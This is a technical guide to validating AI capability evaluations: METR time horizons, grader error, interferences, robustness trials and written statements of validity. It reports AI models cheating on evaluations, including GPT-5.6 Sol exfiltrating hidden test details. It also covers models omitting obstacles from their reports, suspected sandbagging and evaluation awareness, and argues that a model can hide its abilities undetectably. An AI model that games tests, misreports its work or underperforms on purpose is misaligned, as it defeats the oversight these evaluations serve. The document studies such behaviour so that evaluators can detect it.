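METR's time horizons depend heavily on human baselines. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for most tasks METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR thinks these times are probably too long, because the contractors know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. Leaving out failed attempts probably shortens the estimates, since the slowest people are most likely to give up.

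Random errors in the human times can also bias the result. Some tasks have long recorded times only because the person who attempted them was slow, and a model that solves such a task looks better than it is. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might cut the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

For the example test, the laboratory could ask software researchers to attempt a sample of the tasks using the same tools as the model. A model at the threshold of 0.50 would be far behind the researchers if they succeeded 95% of the time, but almost their equal if they succeeded 55% of the time. A human baseline shows how hard the tasks are for people and whether anyone can solve them, but not whether the tasks represent research.

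#### Models and solutions of known quality

The easiest check is to submit an empty answer and a known correct solution for every task, which the laboratory can do without running a model. Every empty answer should fail and every correct solution should pass. Chemists do the same when they check that a blank sample reads zero and that a sample with a known amount added reads correctly.

The laboratory can then run stored models that engineers have used for months. If the engineers agree that one model struggles to fix simple bugs while another handles whole projects, the test should give them clearly different scores. That would show that the score responds to capability, but not that 0.42 is the right value for either model, since nobody has independently measured how often they succeed at research.

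#### Another test

When METR could not get a firm result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. From these, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks (METR, 2026).

Agreement between tests is more convincing if they use different tasks, scaffolds and graders. Two coding tests with automatic grading may agree because they omit the same kinds of work. The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks in general overstate what models can do at work because they favour tasks a program can mark.

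#### Real work

Some evidence for Naam's argument comes from inside a developer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's usual scoring had put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at about 11 hours in June. On its face, the benchmark implies a much longer horizon than the research tasks do.

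Part of the gap may arise because METR counts the hours a competent newcomer would need, while OpenAI's tasks presumably came from staff who knew the code and could work faster. The mix of tasks also matters, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. A laboratory that used such figures as a reference would have to match the mix of tasks to the construct its own evaluation measures.

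An experiment can give a cleaner comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This result would support a capability test that also ranked Fable 5 higher, but because the pilot used only one task, it could not show whether the test's scores were right for research as a whole.

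The example laboratory might ask researchers to give the model 40 of their own recent jobs and judge the results. Suppose they accept 12, a success rate of 0.30, compared with 0.42 on the test. The difference is 0.12, but its standard uncertainty is 0.09, so the true difference could be from about −0.06 to 0.30. The laboratory should enter the difference and its uncertainty in the dossier and leave the score as it is. Subtracting 0.12 would lower the score enough to clear the model, even though the evidence is also compatible with no bias.

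### Grader error

Every score in the example test depends on the grader, so the grader needs a separate check. Two people independently mark 110 outputs, drawn at random from the 500 runs, and settle their disagreements without seeing the grader's verdicts.

| | People judge correct | People judge incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 44 | 2 |
| Grader rejects | 2 | 62 |
| Total | 46 | 64 |

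The grader's sensitivity, the share of correct outputs it accepts, is 44/46, or 0.957. Its specificity, the share of incorrect outputs it rejects, is 62/64, or 0.969.

The outputs that the grader accepts consist of correct ones that it recognises and incorrect ones that it lets through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that epidemiologists use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

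corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the example test, this is

(0.42 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.957 + 0.969 − 1) = 0.42.

The score stays the same because the two kinds of error cancel out. The grader wrongly rejected two outputs and wrongly accepted two.

The correction still adds uncertainty, because 110 outputs give only rough estimates of the error rates. The standard errors are 0.030 for sensitivity and 0.022 for specificity. Each changes the corrected rate by about 0.014, so the two together give a standard uncertainty of

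√(0.014² + 0.014²) ≈ 0.02,

which is the grader's entry in the uncertainty budget.

Dividing by 0.925 also increases the sampling error of the score by roughly 8%. The example omits this increase. Including it would raise the combined uncertainty from 0.053 to 0.055 and the upper limit from 0.507 to 0.510, so the model would still not be cleared.

#### When the correction matters more

The two kinds of error cancel only near a success rate of 0.42. If the model scored 0.08 on interpreting results and the grader had the same error rates there, the corrected rate would be 0.05, and more than a third of the accepted outputs would be wrong. If the observed score is below 0.031, the formula gives a negative rate, and the laboratory should report the rate as indistinguishable from zero and give an upper limit.

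The grader's error rates can also change from one model to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A grader that relies on a model's own final report could accept more failures from the newer models, even if it performed well on the older one. The laboratory should mark a fresh sample for every model it tests, which is why the example's 110 outputs come from the reporting run.

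The formula treats human verdicts as the truth, but people make mistakes too, so the dossier should report how often the two markers agreed before they discussed their answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also suggests using several graders or marking rubrics, and prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many automatic grades with a small number of human ones.

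#### Consistent but wrong graders

A grader can be statistically reliable and still mark the wrong thing. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026), a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, examined a language model that marked other models' answers on nine dimensions, with six questions for each. On the tool-use dimension, the six marks agreed well enough to meet the usual standard for internal consistency, but the grader was penalising models for not using tools in a condition where they had none. Comparing the six marks with one another could not have exposed this error. Comparing scores between conditions with and without tools did.

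Answer keys can also contain errors. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* reports grading mistakes in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that was confident and right looked overconfident when the key was wrong. When the researchers used only verified tasks, nearly every agent appeared better at predicting its own success. In the example test, people should therefore judge each output against the task, not the grader's key.

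### Interference

In chemistry, an interference is anything other than the substance being measured that changes the reading. In a capability test, the main interferences are contamination and shortcuts, which raise the score; refusals, which lower it; and evaluation awareness, which can do either. When the laboratory wants to rule out a threshold, interferences that lower the score are more dangerous than those that raise it.

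#### Contamination

A test is contaminated if the model was trained on the test's tasks or close copies of them. The International Network warns that training on a benchmark's format alone can also raise scores. Keeping tasks private reduces the risk, but the laboratory has to send them to whoever runs the model. METR, for example, tests open-source models on its private tasks only through providers that agree not to retain the data.

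To measure the effect, the example laboratory could rewrite 30 tasks so that the old answers no longer work, and run both versions five times. The difference between the two scores would have a standard error of 0.04 from run noise, so a drop of more than about 0.08 on the rewritten tasks would suggest the model had relied on memory. The score might also drop because the rewriting made the tasks harder. The laboratory could test this by running both versions on a model trained before the original tasks existed, because memory could not explain a drop in that model's score.

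#### Shortcuts and the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model takes a shortcut when it gets a task marked as solved without doing the work. METR calls this cheating and defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did both. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

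The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting a cheated run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

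Far less cheating could decide the outcome of the example test. If reviewers found shortcuts in four of the 210 successful runs and marked them as failures, the score would fall from 0.420 to 0.412 and the upper limit from 0.507 to 0.499, and the model would be cleared because it had cheated. When the purpose is to rule out a threshold, closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks is safer than marking the runs as failures. Until then, the laboratory can count the cheated runs as successes when it calculates the upper limit. If a model cheats so often that this limit becomes meaningless, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the test is inconclusive.

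The dossier should give the score under all three treatments and state which one decides the verdict. It also needs a new measurement for each model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by Gray Swan in which the rate of bypassing ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can also influence a given model's rate.

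#### Refusals

Refusals are easy to count when a model declines outright, but harder to spot when it gives a vague answer or leaves out a step without saying so. The International Network knows of no robust way to prevent unintended refusals and recommends analysing the logs for them.

The best experiment is to run the same tasks on a version of the model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR calls it "railfree". The dossier should record the difference in score between the two versions. A laboratory without such access can bound the effect of refusals by counting each one as a success. If ten of the example test's 500 runs had ended in refusals, this would raise the score to 0.44. The bound covers only the refusals that reviewers recognised.

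#### Evaluation awareness

Models can often recognize when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and a post by thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The same post reports that scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests had fallen slightly, and thezvi worries that the model might be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Chance or a change in how often the model refuses could also explain a small fall, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

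The example laboratory could prepare two versions of each of 30 tasks. One would contain signs of a test, such as a folder named "eval" and a tidy project with no history. The other would look like a researcher's ordinary working directory. With five runs of each version, the difference in score would again have a standard error of about 0.04, so the experiment could miss a small effect. It could also miss a large one if the model recognised both versions as tests.

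Reviewers can also count the transcripts in which the model mentions that it may be in a test. The International Network wants evaluators to report such remarks but warns that their absence does not prove that a model is unaware. Measuring awareness that a model doesn't express remains an open research problem. A dossier can therefore include a lower bound for how often the model recognised the test, and the measured difference between the two versions, but these results cannot show that the model behaved as it would outside a test.

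#### Transcript review and its error rates

Evaluators detect most of these interferences by reading transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did during a run. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to look for suspected cheating in its logs. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. For more detailed practices, the International Network refers evaluators to a joint paper on log analysis by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

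Transcript review is also a measurement, so it needs its own validation. The International Network asks evaluators to compare automatic scanners with human labels on a representative sample. A sample of only flagged runs does not meet this requirement, because it can show how many flags were false but not how many shortcuts the scanner missed.

Suppose a scanner flags 12 of the 210 successful runs in the example test. Reviewers also read 60 of the other 198, chosen at random, and find no shortcuts. At 95% confidence, as many as eight of the 198 could still contain a shortcut, and four are enough to change the verdict. To exclude four or more, the reviewers would have to read 104 unflagged runs without finding any, and reading all 210 successes would not be much more work.

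Reviewers can overlook shortcuts even in the runs they read. The laboratory can measure how often this happens by planting known examples among the transcripts. If the reviewers found 18 of 20, their estimated detection rate would be 90%, though with so few examples the true rate could be as low as 72%. The planted shortcuts should include subtle ones, since a reviewer who spots a deleted test may still miss a copied answer. The dossier should record a separate detection rate for each kind of interference, because a scanner that finds nearly all outright refusals may be poor at finding sandbagging.

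### Working range

Every test has a floor, below which it cannot distinguish between weak models, and a ceiling, above which it cannot distinguish between strong ones. In the example test, a model that never succeeded would still score about 0.03 because the grader accepts some wrong outputs, and a perfect model would score only about 0.96 because the grader rejects some correct ones. Tasks that nobody can solve would lower the ceiling further. The threshold of 0.50 is far from both limits, so neither prevents the laboratory from measuring a model near it.

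#### METR's 16-hour limit

The ceiling on METR's time horizons is less obvious because METR fits a curve to the results, and the curve continues past the longest tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If those five tasks varied as much as the tasks in the example test, and the model attempted each one six times, the model's success rate on them would have a standard error of 0.17.

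METR gave the warning when it reported its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a horizon of 16 hours or more with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If a policy set its threshold at a horizon of 8 hours, the evaluator could conclude that the model had reached it, because the whole interval is above 8 hours. The evaluator could not tell from this result whether the model's horizon was closer to 16 hours or to 50. METR also thought that its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public models at the time, so a test can remain useful for detecting a large jump in capability after it has stopped giving precise values.

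A few months earlier, in January 2026, METR (2026) had extended the range by increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models considerably. By November, METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included in its title the observation that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that people would need far longer to complete. Adding these tasks extends the range, but it also makes the results depend more on the accuracy of their estimated lengths, because nobody had timed people completing them.

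#### Coverage of different kinds of task

Range also covers the kinds of work in a test. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a ten-hour horizon on software might therefore have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes on visual computer work.

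METR's November update found a similar unevenness within AI research. Models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend more on judgement than on coding.

For the example test, the dossier could contain a table with the four sub-skills as rows and human time per task as columns. Each cell would give the number of tasks and the model's success rate. An empty cell would mark work the test doesn't cover. If the table showed no interpretation tasks longer than an hour, the laboratory could not use a score of 0.42 to make claims about long studies, even if the overall uncertainty were small.

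#### Unequal steps on the scale

Within the range, equal differences in the reported result may not represent equal differences in capability. Chemists check for this when they test whether an instrument's response is linear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) made a similar check using METR's 228 tasks and results for 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. The paper instead estimated this relationship from the results. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost linearly outside that region.

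As a result, a model can need much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters a great deal for a trend line that crosses the flat region, but less for a decision about a threshold of several hours, because that threshold lies on the steeper part of the curve. Fithian recommends publishing plots of the relationship beside the horizons, particularly when evaluators add longer tasks.

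### Robustness

A robustness trial changes details of the method to find out which ones the laboratory has to control. The changes should be about as large as those another competent team might make by accident or through a reasonable reading of the instructions. The Princeton researchers' comment to NIST suggests rewording prompts, altering data formats or the order of fields, and introducing faults such as timeouts. In their tests of 14 models, agents often coped well with real technical faults but failed when someone phrased the same request differently.

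#### A small design for the example test

The example laboratory wants to examine the prompt format, the scaffold, the provider and the grader model. Changing one setting at a time would miss cases where the effect of one depends on another. On ARC-AGI-3, for instance, reasoning effort made a large difference in one harness and hardly any in the other. The laboratory therefore tests every combination of two prompts, two scaffolds and two providers, eight configurations in all.

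It uses a stored reference model that both providers offer, and runs each of the 100 tuning tasks once per configuration. It does not use the reporting tasks. At an average of $10 a run, the 800 runs cost about $8,000. The scores below are invented.

| Prompt | Scaffold | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Frozen version | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Reworded | Frozen version | 0.39 | 0.41 |
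| Original | Alternative | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Reworded | Alternative | 0.30 | 0.36 |

To find the effect of the scaffold, the laboratory subtracts the mean of the four scores with the frozen version from the mean of the four with the alternative:

0.335 − 0.415 = −0.08.

The same calculation gives −0.02 for the reworded prompt and 0.01 for provider B. Each effect compares 400 runs with 400 others on the same tasks, so if run noise is about the same as in the main test, its standard error is

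√(0.1211/400 + 0.1211/400) = 0.025.

The scaffold clearly affects the score. The other two effects are no larger than chance would produce, but the trial does not establish that they are zero. The 95% interval for the prompt runs from about −0.07 to 0.03, and an effect of −0.07 would be nearly as large as the guard band. Excluding an effect of that size would take more runs. A laboratory can also use the table to check whether the settings affect each other. The scaffold lowers the score by 0.07 with provider A and 0.09 with provider B, so there is no sign that its effect depends on the provider.

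Testing the grader model requires no further runs, because a second grader can mark the same 800 outputs. Suppose it rejects 28 outputs that the first accepted and accepts 12 that the first rejected. The score falls by 16/800, or 0.02, with a standard error of 0.008. The trial can detect this small effect because both graders marked the same outputs. It does not show which grader is right, so people should mark the 40 outputs on which the graders disagree.

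#### Using the results

If everyone who uses the method runs the frozen version of the scaffold, the laboratory should specify the scaffold exactly and leave its effect out of the uncertainty budget. If the alternative scaffold had scored 0.08 higher, the result would also have been evidence of an elicitation shortfall.

A provider is harder to keep constant. The International Network warns that faults in the software that runs a model, or in the template that formats its conversations, can degrade its performance without showing up clearly in the average score. The laboratory could reduce this risk by naming one provider in the method and rerunning a few tasks with known results before every test. If it has to allow several providers, the uncertainty budget should include the differences between them, unless the teams in the interlaboratory comparison already used different providers.

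## Writing the limitations and the statement of validity

Once a laboratory has measured a method's errors, it has to tell users what they may conclude from the scores. Part six of the dossier lists the conditions under which a score would be misleading, and part seven is a signed statement of whether the method is valid.

### What a limitation entry contains

The statement "Our results may underestimate the model's capabilities because elicitation was limited" is true of nearly every evaluation. A reader can't tell from it whether better elicitation would raise a score of 0.42 to 0.43 or to 0.80, or whether the difference matters for the decision.

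A usable entry for the example test would be: "At the frozen token budget, the score is too low. The last doubling of the budget added 0.03 on the tuning tasks, and projections for larger budgets run from 0.45 to about 0.52. Nobody may use the score to conclude that a model is below the threshold." This entry states the condition, the direction and likely size of the error, the evidence, and the conclusion that users may not draw. The table gives other invented entries in the same form.

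| Condition | Direction and likely size of the error | Evidence | Claim it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is stronger than those in the validation study | Either direction; size unknown | Team comparison on an earlier model only | Any conclusion before the laboratory repeats the budget and grader checks on the new model |
| Some successes may be shortcuts | Too high, by 0.002 for each shortcut | Reviewers found 18 of 20 planted shortcuts | That a model has reached the threshold, until reviewers have read every successful run |
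| The tasks stand in for researchers' own work | From 0.06 too low to 0.30 too high | Researchers accepted 12 of 40 real jobs | That the model could do 42% of a researcher's work |
| The test supplies the research question | Too high for research as a whole; size unknown | Definition of the construct | That the model could run a research programme |

If the laboratory cannot estimate the size of an error, it should say so in the entry and forbid every claim that depends on the error being small.

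The Forensic Science Regulator, which sets standards for forensic laboratories in England and Wales, lists several kinds of restriction. A laboratory can exclude certain circumstances, inputs or ranges, require additional work, or withhold certain types of result. The example laboratory could withhold one type of result by leaving "below the threshold" off its reporting form. Mukundan and colleagues recommend building restrictions into interfaces and staff procedures in this way, because a limitation that appears only in technical documentation may have little effect on how people use a score.

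### Models stronger than those in the validation study

A laboratory validates its method on existing models and then applies it to a new one, which is usually more capable. A chemist who has validated a method for up to 50 milligrams of nitrogen per litre can dilute a more concentrated sample to bring it within that range. An evaluator cannot do the same with a model. Cutting its token budget would lower the score, but the result would describe only the restricted model.

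The laboratory can remeasure some figures on every new model, including the run noise, the spread between tasks, the grader's errors and the gain from a larger budget. Other figures, such as the differences between teams and the share of planted shortcuts that reviewers notice, come only from the validation study. The dossier should list these carried-over figures and state how wrong each could be before the verdict changed. In the example test, the entry for the differences between teams would be about 0.042, the limit above which the method fails its uncertainty criterion.

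The laboratory can also check how well its figures carry over to a new model by treating an older model as new. Suppose the last doubling of the budget added 0.01 on one stored model and 0.02 on its successor. The budget would meet the criterion on both, but the rise in the gain would suggest that the budget might fail on the next model, as it does in the example test, where the gain is 0.03.

This check gives little protection against abrupt changes. METR's results for earlier models, for example, would have been a poor guide to how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

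### From test tasks to harm in the world

Under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025), laboratories first try a new method on simulated casework or mock scenes and then on real casework where that is possible and permitted. An evaluator studying biological weapons can't take the second step and has to use written questions or harmless procedures instead.

Such substitutes can mislead in either direction. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, assumes an attacker with general scientific literacy and repeated access to the model, but no laboratory. Good written answers might exaggerate what such a person could do by hand. The same test might understate how much the model would help a trained group with equipment. The limitation entry should therefore name the attacker the test represents.

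Omitted capabilities are easier to identify, because the definition of the construct lists them. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a claim that an AI system shows the least bias and hallucination in patient care, when the tests mostly covered electronic medical records. The example test similarly doesn't cover all of "research", because the model never has to choose a question. This omission limits what a high score can show. It doesn't weaken a rule-out if choosing a question is a necessary part of research, because a model that fails when given a question could not do the whole job either.

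The statement of validity should avoid calling a model safe or dangerous, because even a perfect capability evaluation would not measure risk. *FUSE* points out that harm also depends on where the model is deployed, what its users intend and whether anything filters its outputs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt to.

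A lack of known incidents doesn't fill this gap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) warns in its guidance on eye damage that an absence of reported injuries is not in itself evidence that a chemical is harmless, because exposures are generally unknown. Likewise, a year without reported misuse of a model is weak evidence of what it can or can't do unless somebody knows how many people tried to misuse it.

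### Why a method may be valid in only one direction

An honest success shows that a model can do a task. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the laboratory did not elicit it, or that the model held back. Mukundan and colleagues explain that if several explanations predict the same observations, collecting more of those observations cannot distinguish between them. Running the example test 5,000 times instead of 500 would make the score of 0.42 more precise, but all three explanations would remain possible.

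*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives this argument a mathematical form, describing models and evaluators by which inputs they can tell apart. If a model can detect a flaw in a proof that its evaluator would miss, it can answer as though the flaw were undetected, and the evaluator sees what it would see from a weaker model. If the evaluator can tell two proofs apart and the model cannot, the model must answer both in the same way, so an evaluator that tries both will discover the weakness. A model can therefore hide an ability to draw distinctions but cannot fake one. If it imitates a weaker model exactly, no test of its behaviour can expose the imitation, however many prompts the evaluator tries.

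Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour must assume that the model is cooperating. The theorem shows what is possible in principle and does not estimate how often models conceal their abilities. It also assumes that the model can work out the right imitation, which may be difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

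A dossier that rules out a capability should state the assumption that the model cooperated with the evaluation, and give the evidence for it. This assumption may be easy to defend for a weak model, because hiding a capability convincingly takes skill. For a frontier model, the laboratory needs evidence beyond ordinary test runs. Mahran cites published work in which adding noise to a model's weights exposed sandbagging, but this check requires access to the weights.

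Some harmful outputs would be impractical to rule out even with a cooperative model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if a harmful output is rare enough, its absence from any practical number of trials is not informative evidence of safety. For example, no harmful outputs in 500 independent runs would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of 0.6%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 10,000 times could expect about 60 successes. The limit depends on the scoring rule, because counting borderline outputs as harmful makes the event more common and easier to detect.

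*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. That doesn't mean ruling out is always the weaker direction. Toxicologists use tests that are valid for different conclusions:

- Under OECD's *Draft test guideline 437*, a positive result is enough to classify a chemical as causing serious eye damage. The test can also identify chemicals that need no classification, but a result that supports neither conclusion requires further testing.
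- Under OECD's *TG 492* (2017), a negative result can show that a chemical needs no classification, while a positive result requires further testing.
- OECD's *Draft updated test guideline 496* covers a test that is not valid as a stand-alone replacement for testing on rabbits, but can positively identify chemicals that cause serious eye damage.

The errors a test makes determine which conclusions it can support. Tests that aim to identify harmless chemicals produce many false positives, according to the OECD's guidance, so a positive result from one of them is weak evidence of harm. Toxicologists can be more confident in a negative result, but an AI model, unlike a chemical, may underperform on purpose. An AI evaluator therefore needs evidence about elicitation and concealment before placing the same confidence in a negative result.

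### How cheating weakens a rule-in

Passing a task proves ability only if the model solved it as intended. A model can also pass by finding the answer key, remembering a published solution or satisfying a lenient grader. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with detected cheating. A method with no protection against such false passes is not valid for concluding that a model has reached a capability threshold.

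Suppose the example laboratory later tests a stronger model, which succeeds in 300 of 500 runs. If the uncertainty is still 0.053, the lower limit is

0.60 − 1.645 × 0.0526 = 0.513,

which is above the threshold. If reviewers then find shortcuts in seven of the 300 successes and mark them as failures, the score falls to 0.586 and the lower limit to just under 0.50. Seven bad runs would undo the conclusion.

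Ruling the threshold in is still easier than ruling it out, because reviewers can read all 300 successful transcripts. To rule it out, the laboratory would have to show that no untried prompt, tool or budget would raise the score enough, and that search has no clear stopping point. Reviewers will still miss some shortcuts, but the laboratory can estimate how many. If they found three and might catch only 72% of those present, the likely total would be about four, too few to change this verdict.

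An elicitation shortfall does not weaken a rule-in, because better elicitation would only raise the score further.

### Four verdicts on a method

Under the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance, a validation report ends with one of four recommendations: use the method as it is, use it with additional safeguards, modify it, or don't use it. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish claims that are too unclear to test, claims with insufficient evidence, claims supported for a limited use, and claims that the evidence contradicts. A dossier for AI tests could combine the two schemes as follows.

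| Verdict | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The method meets every criterion for the whole intended use | Laboratories may use it as written |
| Valid with restrictions | The evidence supports only some uses, or requires extra safeguards | Laboratories may use it only for the named purposes and with the safeguards |
| Not valid | The method fails an essential criterion and no narrower use is defensible, or the evidence contradicts the claim | Laboratories stop using it and review decisions based on it |
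| No validated method available | No method has enough evidence behind it, or the claim is too vague to test | Evaluators disclose the gap, and any decision rests on other evidence |

The verdict should not average the criteria. Excellent precision can't compensate for an inadequate token budget, because the evaluation would still be measuring the wrong thing.

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when they have no validated or sufficiently reliable method for a question. Anthropic's threshold of doubled AI progress is plausibly such a question, since nobody has shown how to infer that rate from task scores. Decision-makers may still have to act without a validated method. Regulators, for example, have long relied on the rabbit eye test, although the OECD says nobody ever formally validated it. Disclosure would at least make clear that decision-makers are relying on judgement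 or custom.

### The verdict on the method and the result for one model

A verdict on a method covers every model within the method's scope, while a result concerns one model. Even a valid method can give an inconclusive result when a score is close to the threshold, and a restricted method can still give a firm result within its permitted use.

Combining the two can make an inconclusive result look reassuring. The Forensic Science Regulator asks laboratories to consider whether courts will understand what it means when a method produces no result, such as no DNA profile. A juror might take it to mean that nobody touched the object. A reader of the example test could similarly take "threshold not reached" to mean "below the threshold".

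The laboratory should report an inconclusive result for the model that scored 0.42. The result would still be inconclusive if more tasks brought the upper limit below 0.50, because the budget problem would remain.

### A completed summary for the example test

The Forensic Science Regulator's Code specifies a plain-language statement of no more than two A4 pages on the method's strengths, weaknesses and limitations. The Regulator's earlier guidance lists the main contents: who approved the method, the scope of the validation, restrictions, caveats, accreditation, key applications and inadvisable uses.

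The hypothetical laboratory tried to validate a method for showing that a model has not reached the capability threshold, and the method failed. If the laboratory now offers the same method for showing that a model has reached the threshold, it could appear to be changing the requirements to fit the results. It should therefore record this new use in a dated revision of the requirements and apply it only from the next model onwards.

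| Entry | Example test (invented) |
|---|---|
| Method | Autonomous software research test, version 1.0: 100 reporting tasks, five runs each, with a frozen scaffold, token budget and grader |
| Verdict | Valid with restrictions. The method is fit to show that a model has reached the threshold of 0.50, subject to transcript review. It is not fit to show that a model is below the threshold until a larger budget no longer raises the score appreciably. |
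| Uncertainty | Pass: 0.053, against a maximum of 0.06 |
| Grader check | Pass: people marked 110 outputs, against a minimum of 100 |
| Token budget | Fail: the last doubling added 0.03, against a maximum of 0.02 |
| Scope | Language models that can operate a command line; the comparison between teams used an earlier model |
| Approved use | Ruling the threshold in when the lower 95% limit is above 0.50 and reviewers have read every successful run |
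| Inadvisable uses | Ruling the threshold out; ranking developers; forecasting; claims about cyber or biological capability, or about risk |
| Caveats | Scores are lower bounds on what a model could do with a larger budget, provided its successes are honest. Reviewers may miss shortcuts or memorised answers. The test supplies the research question. |
| Work needed before ruling out | Raise the budget until a further doubling adds at most 0.02; recalculate the uncertainty; give evidence that the model is not holding back |
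| Accreditation | None |
| Approval | Name, role, signature and date |

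## Setting the conditions for revalidation

A statement of validity describes a method as it was when the statement was signed. Part eight of the dossier lists later changes that could make the statement wrong and the testing each one requires.

Clause 7.2.2.2 of the standard, in the online copy *Validation of Methods*, requires a laboratory that changes a validated method to determine the influence of the change and to validate the method again if the change affects the original validation. OLAS requires less validation for a minor modification of a recognised method than for a new method. It also expects laboratories to keep adding quality-control results to the validation file.

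This rule concerns changes a laboratory makes to its own method. A capability test can also become invalid while its method stays the same, because a new model behaves differently, someone publishes the tasks, or a regulator moves the threshold. The dossier has to cover these events too.

### Triggers and responses

The laboratory can respond to a change by recording it and explaining why it should not affect scores, by running a partial study that repeats only the relevant experiments, or by running a full study that repeats the whole validation plan. The table lists proposed responses for the example test.

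| Trigger | Response | What the example laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| New model generation | Partial study | Repeats the token-budget check, the human marking of outputs and the searches for shortcuts and refusals |
| New modality, such as operating a computer by sight | Full study | Redefines the construct and writes new tasks |
| Scaffold | Record only for a fix that leaves the model's inputs and tools unchanged; otherwise partial study | Runs the old and new scaffolds on the same stored models |
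| Grader model | Partial study | Has both graders mark the same stored outputs; people settle the disagreements |
| Serving provider | Record only if the validation covered the provider; otherwise partial study | Runs the reference model through both providers |
| Token or time budget | Partial study | Measures the gain from the new budget and from doubling it again |
| Leaked tasks | Partial study; full study if most tasks have leaked | Replaces the leaked tasks and compares scores on old and new ones |
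| Scores near the ceiling | Full study of the extended range | Adds harder tasks, checks the answer key and tries a second statistical analysis |
| Revised threshold | Record only if the new threshold is well inside the working range; otherwise full study | Recalculates the guard band and checks the acceptance criteria |
| Expiry date | Partial study | Reruns the reference model and audits 20 randomly chosen tasks |

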